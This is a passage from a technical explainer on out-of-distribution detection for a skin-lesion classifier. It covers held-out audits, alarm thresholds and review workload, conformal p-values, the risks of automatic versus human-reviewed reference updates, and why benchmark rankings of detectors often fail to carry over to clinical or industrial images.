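4. Hold out whole sites or periods. Remove every image from one clinic from the reference and calibration sets, then measure how often the detector flags that clinic's images. A random split would leave pictures from the same camera, and perhaps the same patient, on both sides.
5. Report false alarms for each condition, along with the number of images tested.
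6. Hold out one known disease at a time and check under which conditions the detector misses it. Have an expert inspect the references closest to the missed images, since some of them may be contaminated.

In step 5, an overall rate can hide a serious problem. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Camera | References | Images tested | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 900 | 36 | 4% |
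| B | 300 | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| C | 12 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 8,312 | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |

Nearly half of the patients photographed with camera C would get a false alarm, even though the overall rate of 5.5% is close to a 5% target. With only 20 images from camera C, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%. Even if none of those images had set off an alarm, a false alarm rate of up to 14% would still be plausible.

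Holding out a site from the reference set gives an optimistic estimate of the detector's performance at new sites if the classifier's training data included images from that site. The detector no longer has those images as references, but the classifier's features still reflect what it learned from them. A site that contributed no training images is a better test.

The audit can find only gaps that someone thought to list and record. If nobody records which patients use tanning lotion, the average will hide its effect. Testing on held-out clinics that all bought the same camera can't show how the detector will perform on the next camera model, and held-out diseases may be easier to detect than the one that later appears in deployment. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate in every cell of the table could still miss most carcinomas.

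## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping the reference set current

Engineers usually set a detector's threshold so that it flags a chosen share of the calibration images, often 5%.

Researchers favor a threshold that flags 5% of in-distribution images because it matches FPR95. Using a common operating point makes papers comparable, but it doesn't account for the harm from a missed carcinoma or the number of dermatologists available to review alarms.

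### The daily workload

Suppose a skin-screening service processes 100,000 images a day, of which 100 are OOD. Its detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and catches 70% of the OOD images. Each day it flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ID images and 70 OOD images, so only 1.4% of its 5,065 alarms are genuine. On a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, 93% of the same detector's alarms would be genuine.

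The effect of a stricter threshold depends on how the scores of in-distribution and OOD images overlap. If both sets of scores follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector that catches 70% of OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate scores them 2.17 standard deviations higher on average than in-distribution images. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94. The last column assumes that a review takes one minute.

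| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | OOD images caught | Genuine share of alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 70 of 100 | 1.4% | 84 hours |
| 1% | 999 | 44 of 100 | 4.2% | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 18 of 100 | 15% | 2 hours |

Loosening the threshold from 0.1% to 1% requires about 36 extra reviews for each additional OOD image caught. Loosening it from 1% to 5% requires about 150. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease, and a clinic might reasonably accept far more reviews to find a cancer than to find an irrelevant photo.

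Staffing also limits the choice of threshold. One person can review 480 images in eight hours, which allows a false alarm rate of about 0.45%, and at that threshold the detector catches only a third of the OOD images. If the service kept the 5% threshold with one reviewer, its backlog would grow by almost 4,600 images a day. Reviewers who see 71 false alarms for every genuine one may also start to dismiss alarms without looking closely.

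The service therefore needs a fallback that still works when the queue is full. It could withhold the automatic diagnosis and offer the patient an ordinary appointment, although this only moves the work to that appointment. An easier first step is to ask the nurse to retake the picture, which may clear alarms caused by blur or poor lighting. Neither measure helps with the OOD images that the detector accepts. At the strictest threshold in the table, 82 of the 100 OOD images would still get an automatic diagnosis.

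### Conformal p-values

A *conformal p-value* expresses a score as a rank among the calibration scores. If higher scores are more suspicious and there are n calibration images, the p-value of a new image is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If ten of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, its p-value is (10 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.011. To aim for a 5% false alarm rate, the detector flags every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, uses the same formula with the inequality reversed because low scores are the extreme ones there.

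The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. Put the 999 calibration scores and the score of a new ID image in order, and assume there are no ties. If the new image is just like the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. Its p-value is its rank from the top divided by 1,000, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is 50/1,000, or exactly 5%. Ties can only raise the p-value. For any level α, then,

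P(p ≤ α) ≤ α for a new ID image

The 1 in the formula counts the new image, and it matters most when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration images, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so a detector with a 5% limit can never raise an alarm. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration images.

Giving every rank the same probability requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration images and the new ID image would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but images from a new camera generally aren't exchangeable with the calibration images, so the 5% limit may not hold for them. Calibrating on ten pictures from each of 100 patients can also break exchangeability, because pictures of the same patient resemble one another more than they resemble a new patient's. The calibration images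 must also stay separate from the references.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The argument about ranks involves only ID images, so it can't be used to predict how many OOD images the detector will catch. A detector that assigned random scores would have valid p-values, but it would flag carcinomas at the same 5% rate as ID images.

A p-value of 0.011 also doesn't mean the image has a 1.1% chance of being ID. In the screening example, about 1,100 ID images and 45 OOD images a day would have a p-value of 0.011 or less, so 96% of these images would be ID.

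The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, but they have only one. With 999 independent calibration images, the true false alarm rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%, or roughly 3,700 to 6,400 false alarms a day. The relative uncertainty is much larger for stricter limits. With 999 images, a 0.1% limit puts the threshold at the highest calibration score. The expected number of false alarms is then 100 a day, but the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 370.

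Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. They construct p-values that are valid for the particular calibration set in use, and a confidence bound on the false alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once. They also prove that ordinary conformal p-values can control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, but only on average over calibration sets.

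Controlling that share is hard when OOD images are rare. Under the standard procedure, if the service wanted at most 20% of its alarms to be false, it could flag k of the day's 100,000 images only if all k had p-values of at most 0.2k/100,000. With 999 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so at least 500 images would need to have that value. Only about 118 would, so the service would raise no alarms.

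*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) confirms that OOD images in the calibration set usually make a conformal detector miss more OOD images. Deleting every suspicious calibration image can cause too many false alarms. For example, removing the 50 highest of 999 valid scores and resetting the threshold on the rest would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 9.7%. The paper's method instead uses the detector to pick out suspicious images and has people label a limited number of them, such as 50.

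### The case for updating during use

Exchangeability doesn't last if cameras, lamps and patients change. Supporters of updating the reference set argue that it would otherwise describe conditions that no longer exist.

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how badly fixed detectors fail when conditions change. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, fog and snow, to both the ID and OOD images at the strongest standard level. The table gives AUROC for a frozen ImageNet classifier, averaged over five OOD sets.

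| Detector | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.759 | 0.378 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.905 | 0.620 |
| Top probability | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| ODIN | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| DART (updated) | 0.961 | 0.891 |

Nearest neighbors and the original Mahalanobis score did worse than random guessing on corrupted images, so they usually scored corrupted ID photographs as further from the training data than corrupted OOD ones. ODIN, which is also fixed but stores no training features, performed almost as well as it did on clean images. Some of the drop in performance therefore comes from relying on stored features of clean images, and switching to a fixed score that stores no features would avoid that part.

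DART, the method of Lee and colleagues, stores no training images. It keeps a running average of the feature vectors it believes are ID and another of those it believes are OOD, at several layers of the network. Its procedure for each layer is as follows:

1. Split the first batch of images into two groups by the classifier's top probability, using the cutoff that best separates the groups' averages, and compute the average feature vector of each group.
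2. For every later image, measure its distance d₁ to the ID average and d₂ to the OOD average. The OOD score is d₁/(d₁ + d₂).
3. Split the new batch into two groups by this score, discard images that are unusually far from their group's average, and average the rest.
4. Update each running average by keeping 80% of the old value and adding 20% of the new one.
5. After every ten batches, check whether the two averages have swapped places, using the top probability as a guide, and swap them back if so.

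The final score is the mean over the layers. An image at distance 2 from the ID average and 6 from the OOD average gets a score of 0.25. If a yellowing lamp shifts the features of all images by the same amount, the averages soon shift too, and the score returns to about 0.25. The classifier's weights stay the same, and the stored averages take 0.04 megabytes for a ResNet-50.

DART wasn't the best method in every test. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its average AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.836 for OODD, which keeps its ID references fixed and updates only a store of OOD features.

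The second proposal comes from medical imaging, where OOD images are scarcer. In *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2025) start with a detector trained only on ID images and retrain it at intervals on the images it has received. The current detector labels these images without human input, using a threshold that accepts 95% of the training images.

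The method, CSO, combines two scores. The first is an image's distance from the ID images minus a weighted distance from the images labeled OOD so far. The second comes from a neural network trained to separate the two groups. Because a handful of examples can't train a network well, the second score's weight is the number of images labeled OOD divided by 300, capped at 1. With 30 images labeled OOD, the network contributes 10% of the combined score.

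The tests of CSO used chest X-rays with signs of disease, X-rays of body parts other than fingers, and retinal photographs with severe diabetic eye disease. The detector received between 250 and 500 unlabeled images in five or ten rounds, and 10% or 20% of them were OOD. Averaged over the rounds and the three tests, CSO had an FPR95 of 44.8% and an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 57.4% and 0.847 for a fixed Mahalanobis detector. Four of the six competing methods that learned from OOD examples had a higher average FPR95 than the fixed detector, so updating alone did not guarantee an improvement.

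### How unreviewed updates go wrong

Both methods learn from their own predictions, and both were tested with a much higher proportion of OOD images than most clinics will see. In the main DART experiments, half of every batch was OOD. On a ResNet-50 with iNaturalist as the OOD set, AUROC fell from 0.965 with this even split to 0.703 when only a tenth of the images were OOD.

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by starting with five batches that were half OOD and updating the averages more slowly. AUROC was then 0.962 with 10% OOD images and 0.892 with 1%. But a clinic can't assemble such batches unless it can already recognize OOD images. In the screening service, where one image in 1,000 is OOD, about 82% of batches of 200 would contain none. DART would still split each batch into two groups, and its "OOD" average would probably come to describe unusual moles.

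The updates can also reverse the detector. When the ID images had the strongest corruption and the OOD images the mildest, DART's AUROC was 0.0029, meaning it ranked nearly every OOD image as more familiar than nearly every ID image. Lee and colleagues suspect that the check for swapped averages failed because the classifier was less confident about the badly corrupted ID images. They think such a mismatch is unlikely when all images come from the same environment, but a screening service might receive blurry pictures of moles from one clinic and sharp pictures of carcinomas from another.

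CSO's labeling rule would have similar trouble in the screening service. Of the 5,065 images that the initial detector labeled OOD on the first day, 4,995 would be ID, and CSO would learn from them as examples of what to reject. The 30 OOD images that the initial detector missed would join the ID set. CSO's distance score uses an image's two nearest neighbors, so two missed images of the same new disease could be enough to make a third look ID. The detector would then get worse at catching that disease, and the resulting drop in its alarm rate would look like an improvement.

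An updated score also needs an updated threshold. Lee and colleagues computed FPR95 separately for each batch, using the true labels to find the threshold that accepted 95% of its ID images, but those labels aren't available in operation. A threshold from the original calibration set loses its conformal guarantee once the score changes, so engineers would need new ID images to restore the guarantee.

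### Updates that a person reviews

Human review can keep new diseases out of the reference set. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, tested this with PatchCore on the product photographs of MVTec AD. When the detector gets an image wrong, an inspector labels it normal or defective. If the image is normal, the software adds its patch features to the stored references, which takes effect immediately without retraining.

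Adding all 784 patches can do harm, so the recommended version adds only those that are far from every stored patch. The cutoff is the median distance between normal patches and their nearest stored patch, measured before the corrections begin.

The corrections helped most when there were few reference images. When the detector started with ten normal images per product, they closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector with the full training set. AUROC rose significantly for 12 of the 15 products and fell significantly for none. For metal nuts, it rose from 0.677 to 0.927, above the 0.900 of the detector with the full training set and no corrections.

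The gains were smaller with a full reference set. The recommended version significantly raised AUROC for four products, including toothbrushes, from 0.826 to 0.927. Without the distance rule, AUROC fell for six products, four of them significantly, but with the rule the only significant drop was 0.031, for metal grids. Abbas and colleagues measured these changes on images that never entered the reference set. On the images available for correction, performance rose even for products where the detector was getting worse on other images, because a corrected image later matches its own stored patches.

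Using inspectors' corrections for missed defects didn't work. Removing the references closest to a missed defect slightly lowered AUROC for toothbrushes, and storing confirmed defects in a second memory lowered AUROC by 0.226 for pills and 0.299 for screws. So review helps mainly by reducing false alarms.

The simulated reviewer in these experiments always gave the correct label. One defective image mislabeled as normal could add up to 784 wrong patches to the memory. That is about 7% of a 12,000-patch memory, but ten times the size of the 78-patch memory built from ten images. The simulation also reset the threshold after each correction using images already known to be normal, which a factory would have to collect separately.

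Another approach adjusts the threshold and leaves the references unchanged. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) proposes a method in which experts label every flagged image and a small random sample of accepted ones. The sample is essential because reviewing only flagged images would not reveal which OOD images the detector misses. The method uses the labels to calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of OOD images that the detector accepts, which the paper calls the false positive rate, and sets the threshold to keep this bound below a chosen limit.

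Reviewing a random sample of accepted images gives an estimate of how many OOD images the detector misses, which conformal calibration can't provide, but it takes many labels when such images are rare. At the 5% threshold, the screening service accepts 94,935 images a day, 30 of them OOD. Reviewing a random 1% of the accepted images would add 949 reviews a day and find a missed OOD image about once every three days. If a new disease appeared, the estimate could take weeks to reflect it.

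In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) update the scoring rule along with the threshold. Their guarantee assumes constant conditions and correct expert labels, and the method focuses on new classes rather than changes such as noise or resolution. They suggest extending the method by detecting when conditions have changed and restarting the procedure, so that the guarantee would apply separately to each stable period.

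### The need for fresh validation

The other main objection to updating is that tests of the old detector don't apply to the new one. Abbas and colleagues note that correcting a model in regulated manufacturing can take weeks to months of escalation, retraining and revalidation, and they present editing the references directly as a faster alternative. Skipping retraining saves time, but if an edit changes which products pass inspection, the manufacturer must still show that the change is safe.

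The same applies to the skin classifier. Its weights would be unchanged, but a new reference set or threshold would alter which patients get an automatic diagnosis. A predetermined change control plan could arguably cover such updates if it described how staff would select the images and what tests each new version must pass. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a detector that changes after every batch, since there would be no fixed version to test.

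### Comparing update policies

| Policy | Response to a new camera | Main danger | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | False alarms continue until someone intervenes | Staff ignore the alarms or raise the threshold too far | One test covers the version in use |
| Reviewed | False alarms fall after staff check and add images | A wrong label makes a new disease look familiar | Each release needs a test |
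| Automatic | The detector may adapt within a few batches | It absorbs OOD images or reverses its ranking | The version in use keeps changing |

A fixed detector suits a clinic that uses one approved camera and checks it regularly. Automatic updating is easiest to defend where conditions change faster than people can respond, OOD images are common, and a false alarm or missed detection does little harm. A reviewed policy suits the screening service best, provided that staff group changes into occasional releases and do not change the detector between them.

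Each release would have five steps:

1. Track the daily number of alarms. With 100,000 images, chance alone would change the expected 5,065 by only about 70 in a typical day, so a rise to 6,000 is a clear signal. The count doesn't show whether the cause is a new camera or a new disease, so an expert has to look at a sample of the flagged images.
2. Have a second expert confirm any image before it becomes a reference, and leave out cases on which they disagree.
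3. Draw new calibration images at random from everything the service receives, and have experts remove any that are OOD. The false alarms that staff have already reviewed are convenient but unsuitable, because they all have unusually high scores. A threshold set to flag 5% of those would flag only 0.25% of all ID images and catch 26 of the 100 OOD images instead of 70.
4. Test the old and new versions on images that are in neither the reference set nor the calibration set. Include diseases that the classifier wasn't trained on, because a lower false alarm rate may simply mean that the detector now accepts more of everything.
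5. Keep the old version so that staff can restore it if the new one fails in use.

If a new camera causes most of the extra alarms, the service should stop giving automatic diagnoses for that camera's pictures until a release passes these tests. Raising the threshold for every camera would clear the queue sooner, but the detector would miss more new diseases in pictures from the cameras that were working well.

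## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in use

To compare OOD detectors, researchers usually treat one dataset as ID and several others as OOD, compute each detector's AUROC or FPR95 on every OOD set, and average the results. An engineer who uses these averages to choose a detector for the skin classifier assumes that the detectors would rank in roughly the same order at the clinic.

### The case for a common benchmark

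Comparisons between methods were less reliable without a shared test. Yang and colleagues built OpenOOD because some papers reported results only on datasets that suited their methods, and papers that used the same datasets often prepared the images differently. Scores on some older tests had passed 99%, which left little room to distinguish one method from another.

Zhang and colleagues enlarged the benchmark in version 1.5, which covers about 40 methods. Its four standard tests use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1k and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as ID data. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes, and the much smaller NINCO. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

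Zhang and colleagues sorted CIFAR's OOD sets into near and far by their content. ImageNet's classes are too many and too varied for that, so they sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore score lower on ImageNet's near-OOD sets partly because those sets were labelled "near" for being harder to detect.

Version 1.5 also has stricter rules for tuning. Some earlier papers chose their settings on the test images, whereas Zhang and colleagues use separate OOD validation images whose classes don't appear in the OOD test sets. They also found that the OOD images the first version offered for training shared classes with the OOD test images, so a method that trained on them was solving an ordinary classification problem.

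A shared benchmark also lets researchers reuse published results instead of rerunning older detectors. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared a new method with six older detectors on the CIFAR benchmarks. They apparently took the older detectors' figures from Zhang and colleagues, since the two sets match after rounding. The new method slightly varies the classifier's weights and checks whether its output on a new image changes in step with its outputs on trusted images. One version had the highest far-OOD AUROC in the comparison, 0.862 on CIFAR-100 against 0.824 for nearest neighbors. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new method compares all the test images with one another before scoring any of them, while the older detectors score each image alone.

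### No detector wins everywhere

Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on all their benchmarks. ReAct and ASH, which alter the feature vector before computing a score from the outputs, did very well on ImageNet but less well on CIFAR. Nearest-neighbor distance showed the opposite pattern.

CIFAR and ImageNet both consist of everyday photographs, so a different kind of image is a harder test of whether rankings carry over. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed 3.1 million small objects of 444 kinds, mostly foods, as they fell through a prototype industrial sorting machine in front of a blue background. They defined four classification tasks, which range from seven classes of almond to 324 classes of undamaged food. The OOD images have four levels of difficulty:

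- *Near-OOD* images show other foods.
- *Far-OOD* images show things that aren't food, such as glass and stones.
- *Extreme-OOD* images come from four public photograph collections, including ImageNet.
- *Synthetic-OOD* images imitate camera failures and corrupted data.

Each cell below gives AUROC for near-OOD images, then for far-OOD images. The ICONIC-444 figures are averages over the four tasks and two networks.

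| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k | ICONIC-444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.711 / 0.902 | 0.843 / 0.925 |
| Top probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.799 / 0.859 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.759 / 0.895 | 0.776 / 0.847 |

The nearest-neighbor detector performed best on far-OOD images in all four benchmarks. On near-OOD images, each of the three detectors performed best on at least one benchmark, although the differences on CIFAR-100 were tiny.

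A larger and more discouraging comparison covers the seventeen detectors with published averages on both ImageNet and ICONIC-444. Both studies used OpenOOD's implementations. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is −0.06 for near-OOD images and 0.06 for far-OOD images. An engineer at the food plant could have used the ImageNet ranking to rule out RankFeat, which came last on both, but it would have been almost no help in choosing among the other sixteen.

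GRAM, which checks which channels are active together at several layers of the network, changed rank the most. Its near-OOD AUROC was 0.617 on ImageNet, third lowest of the 17 methods, and 0.881 on ICONIC-444, the highest.

The two studies also used different networks, so the images may not be the only reason the rankings differ. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform pictures of single objects produce more orderly features, which favors detectors that use features, while researchers developed many of the competing methods on ImageNet. Dermoscopic pictures also show one object in controlled light, so the ICONIC-444 ranking might suit the skin clinic better than the ImageNet ranking. But lesions vary far more than almonds do, and nobody has tested which ranking fits better.

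### Known objects in the OOD set

Some benchmark scores don't accurately measure OOD detection even on the benchmark itself. In 2023, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein showed that widely used OOD sets for ImageNet contained many objects from ImageNet's own classes. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), more than half of the images in some sets contained such objects. Krumpl and colleagues explain that this can happen when an OOD class overlaps with an ID class, as "hayfield" does with "hay", or when an ID object appears by chance, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky.

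Suppose a share c of the OOD images really show known classes and score like ordinary ID images. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images then accepts 95% of these as well, so

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) × true FPR95 + c × 0.95

If half of the out-of-distribution test images show known objects (c = 0.5), a perfect detector gets an FPR95 of 47.5%. Two detectors that miss 10% and 30% of new objects get 52.5% and 62.5%, which halves the gap between them from 20 points to 10. The ranking of detectors can also change, because a detector scores better if it flags known objects in unusual settings, even though the classifier may have labeled those objects correctly.

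Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO as a replacement and checked its images by hand. It has 5,879 images from 64 classes, or about 92 per class. That is enough to compare detectors' average performance, but not to measure performance on a single class precisely.

Other popular sets still have problems. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that at least one photograph appears in both ImageNet and Places, a set of scenes that many papers use as far-OOD data. In the skin clinic, a folder of "unknown lesions" could easily include melanomas that nobody had diagnosed when the pictures were filed.

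### A trained class labeled as new

The opposite kind of contamination can also occur, when researchers label a class OOD although the classifier was trained on it. Balachandran found such a case while auditing a detector for scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of a document classifier in 25 different patterns, summarizes the classifier's responses in 77 numbers, and computes their Mahalanobis distance from its responses to ID documents. With memos as the OOD class, the detector's AUROC was 0.326.

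A result so far below 0.5 means that the detector usually scored memos as more familiar than the ID documents. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples separated memos from the other documents perfectly in all five runs, so the information needed to recognize them was present. The detector scored memos as familiar because they were one of the document classifier's training classes and the detector's reference set included the training memos, so those scores were correct.

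A simplified example shows how this can push AUROC below 0.5. Suppose one number describes each document, and three trained classes cluster tightly around −2, 0 and 2. A detector that measures distance from the overall mean, 0, gives the middle class the lowest scores. If researchers label the middle class OOD, nearly all its documents score lower than the ID documents, and AUROC is close to 0. If they label the class at 2 OOD instead, its documents score higher than those at 0 and the same on average as those at −2, so AUROC is about 0.75. The size of the error therefore depends on where the leaked class lies among the others, and a leak can go unnoticed because the result looks only mediocre.

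Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data, retrained the classifier and fitted the detector again. The detector's AUROC for memos rose to 0.911. On the classifier's ordinary feature vectors, the AUROC of nearest-neighbor distance rose from 0.634 to 0.924, and that of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937. The detection methods were the same, but this time the classifier had not been trained on memos. After this correction, the elaborate detector did slightly worse than a plain Mahalanobis score.

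Checking for the two symptoms together is a test for leaks that takes little compute. The test raises a warning when a classifier trained on labels separates the OOD class almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95) but the better of two ordinary detectors scores below 0.65. In experiments on CIFAR, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false warning in 32 clean cases. Across 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets, its only warning was for CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, a pair that is hard but has no leak.

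This mistake doesn't seem to explain the standard rankings, but the evidence comes from one researcher and four trained networks, and the audit didn't include the ImageNet benchmarks. The document leak first appeared in Balachandran's own earlier audit, while the original method's developers had correctly kept their OOD class out of training.

Engineers who build their own tests for a frozen skin classifier can't turn keratoses into a new disease by relabeling them, because the classifier was trained on keratoses. Removing them from the reference set helps, but the network has already learned features that distinguish them. In Balachandran's experiments, removing the leaked class from the reference set raised the better detector's AUROC from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00. The higher scores may overestimate how well it would detect a disease the network never learned. The manufacturer could train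 a second classifier without keratoses for the test, but a hospital would need images of diseases that were absent from the training data.

### Why rankings reverse

A detector that scores well on a benchmark, even a clean one, may still fail elsewhere. De la Jara and colleagues studied this with *zero-shot* detectors, which use a vision-language model such as CLIP. The model measures how similar an image is to each class name, so researchers can change the ID classes and data without training or changing the network.

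The table gives FPR95 for five scores on one version of CLIP. MaxLogit is the highest similarity, and MCM is the highest probability after a softmax over the similarities. NegLabel and CSP also compare the image with thousands of unrelated words from WordNet, a lexical database.

| Score | ImageNet-1k | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 41.5% | 81.1% | 56.7% |
| NegLabel | 46.2% | 88.7% | 69.0% |
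| MCM | 60.0% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| MaxLogit | 72.7% | 61.5% | 23.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.6% | 37.7% | 0.2% |

The detection score that performs best on ImageNet misses four fifths of the OOD images on CIFAR-100, and the one that performs worst on ImageNet performs best on the other two benchmarks. Every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on at least one of 17 ID datasets. Replacing CLIP with another vision-language model also often changed which detector performed best.

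De la Jara and colleagues trace the reversals to two kinds of evidence. *Level* is the highest similarity between the image and any class name. *Sharpness* is how far that similarity exceeds the average over all class names. Suppose the classes are three species of bird. A bird photograph has similarities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and a car photograph has 0.15, 0.13 and 0.12. Sharpness is 0.017 for both, so only level can separate them. If one image instead had similarities of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, and another had 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23, their levels would be equal and only sharpness would separate them.

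MCM measures only how much better an image matches one class name than the others, because softmax discards the overall level of the match scores. On a dataset of 200 bird species, where that level separates ID from OOD images, MCM's FPR95 was about 23%, compared with 2% for MaxLogit. MCM does better than MaxLogit on ImageNet, where an ID photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 names much better than the rest. NegLabel's extra words help when they cover the kinds of images the classifier encounters, but the method chose nearly the same words for every dataset, and they suited ImageNet much better than digits.

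As a remedy, De la Jara and colleagues propose accepting an image only if it looks ordinary by every measure. Their method converts the original score, level and sharpness into percentiles among 1,000 ID images and keeps the lowest. An image at the 60th, 40th and 2nd percentiles gets a 2. Over five main benchmarks, this reduced the gap in average FPR95 between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 to 3.3 percentage points, so the choice of detector mattered much less. These results may overstate the method's benefit because it was developed on smaller versions of the same benchmarks, but it also lowered FPR95 in most of their wider tests.

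Some of these findings carry over to a classifier with fixed weights and classes. Its softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, as the basal cell carcinoma with a melanoma probability of 94% showed, whereas an energy score retains it, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the score. The percentages and the results for extra words don't carry over, since the skin classifier doesn't compare images with text. Its class list is also fixed, so its ranking of detectors won't reverse because someone typed in new class names. The risk is that engineers will borrow a ranking from another classifier, or keep an old one after the manufacturer updates the weights. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average, and validating the detector again whenever the ID data or the model changes.

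### Rankings on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* tests 24 post hoc detectors on three medical classifiers to see whether their rankings on everyday photographs hold in medicine. One classifier recognizes dividing cells on tissue slides, another identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal aging on MRI scans. The near-OOD sets include tissue from other cancers and from dogs, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumors.

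*OpenMIBOOD* concludes that findings from natural-image benchmarks do not carry over to medical images, and that choosing the winner of such a benchmark would probably lead to worse results on them. This is the most direct evidence about the skin clinic's choice, but differences in definition may explain part of the result. For a classifier trained on MRI scans, *OpenMIBOOD* counts CT scans of the same patients with the same diagnoses as near-OOD because the classifier would be unreliable on them. OpenOOD's strict rule would count these scans as ID images under changed conditions because their labels are familiar. A method's ranking can therefore change because the benchmark rewards flagging different images, as well as because the images are medical.

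The paper gives the clinic a good reason to distrust the ImageNet ranking, but it doesn't provide a replacement ranking because none of the three classifiers classifies skin images.

### What a good average can hide

Averaging a detector's miss rate over several OOD datasets gives each dataset equal weight, however rare or harmless its contents are in use. Suppose one detector misses 5% of the images in each of four datasets and 80% in a fifth, while another misses 25% in each of the five. The first has the better average, 20% against 25%. But if the fifth dataset contains carcinomas, and carcinomas make up 90% of the unfamiliar images at a clinic, the first detector misses about 73% of the unfamiliar images there and the second misses 25%.

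GRAM had the lowest average FPR95 for far-OOD images of the 22 detectors tested on ICONIC-444, at 19.8%. But on the almond task with a ResNet-18, it accepted 57.6% of cigarette butts and 90.6% of wood pellets. A food company that looked only at the average would miss these failures.

The threshold matters as much as the mixture of images. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and so rejects 5% of them. Krumpl and colleagues argue that few businesses can afford to reject that much good product, so they also report FPR99, which uses a threshold that accepts 99% of ID images. Each table cell gives FPR95, then FPR99.

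| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% / 54.6% | 19.8% / 36.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 2.4% |
| Nearest neighbors | 43.8% / 65.5% | 33.6% / 57.9% | 18.9% / 39.0% | 20.3% / 35.1% |
| Energy | 59.8% / 78.7% | 48.6% / 69.8% | 55.5% / 66.7% | 53.8% / 68.9% |
| Top probability | 68.8% / 87.8% | 60.7% / 82.5% | 57.2% / 75.8% | 62.4% / 79.7% |

At the stricter setting, nearest neighbors misses about two thirds of near-OOD images and more than a third of extreme OOD images, which include photographs unrelated to food sorting.

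A detector with a higher AUROC can still miss more out-of-distribution images at the threshold used in deployment. OpenMax, a score based on how unusual the classifier's outputs are, had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.843 for nearest neighbors. At 95% acceptance, the two missed almost the same share of near-OOD images, but at 99%, OpenMax missed 80.2% and nearest neighbors 65.5%. A plant that chose between them by AUROC and then used the 99% threshold would have picked the detector that missed more.

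A threshold this strict is also less certain when there are few ID test images. It depends on about the 970 highest scores in the full food task, but on only 27 in the almond task.

Tuning can make a detector's benchmark results better than a clinic could achieve. In *OpenMIBOOD*, the validation and test images come from the same OOD datasets, so a detector with adjustable settings can be tuned to the same kinds of shift it is tested on. OpenOOD v1.5 is stricter because it requires the two sets to contain different classes, but engineers still need some OOD images for tuning. For a clinic that has none, a detector tuned only on ID images may be the better choice even if it ranks lower on both benchmarks.

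### A deployment test

None of these studies followed a detector into operation. They show that rankings often change from one test set to another, which makes it doubtful that a public ranking predicts performance in use. The clinic's own images are a better guide, and a test with them would have six steps:

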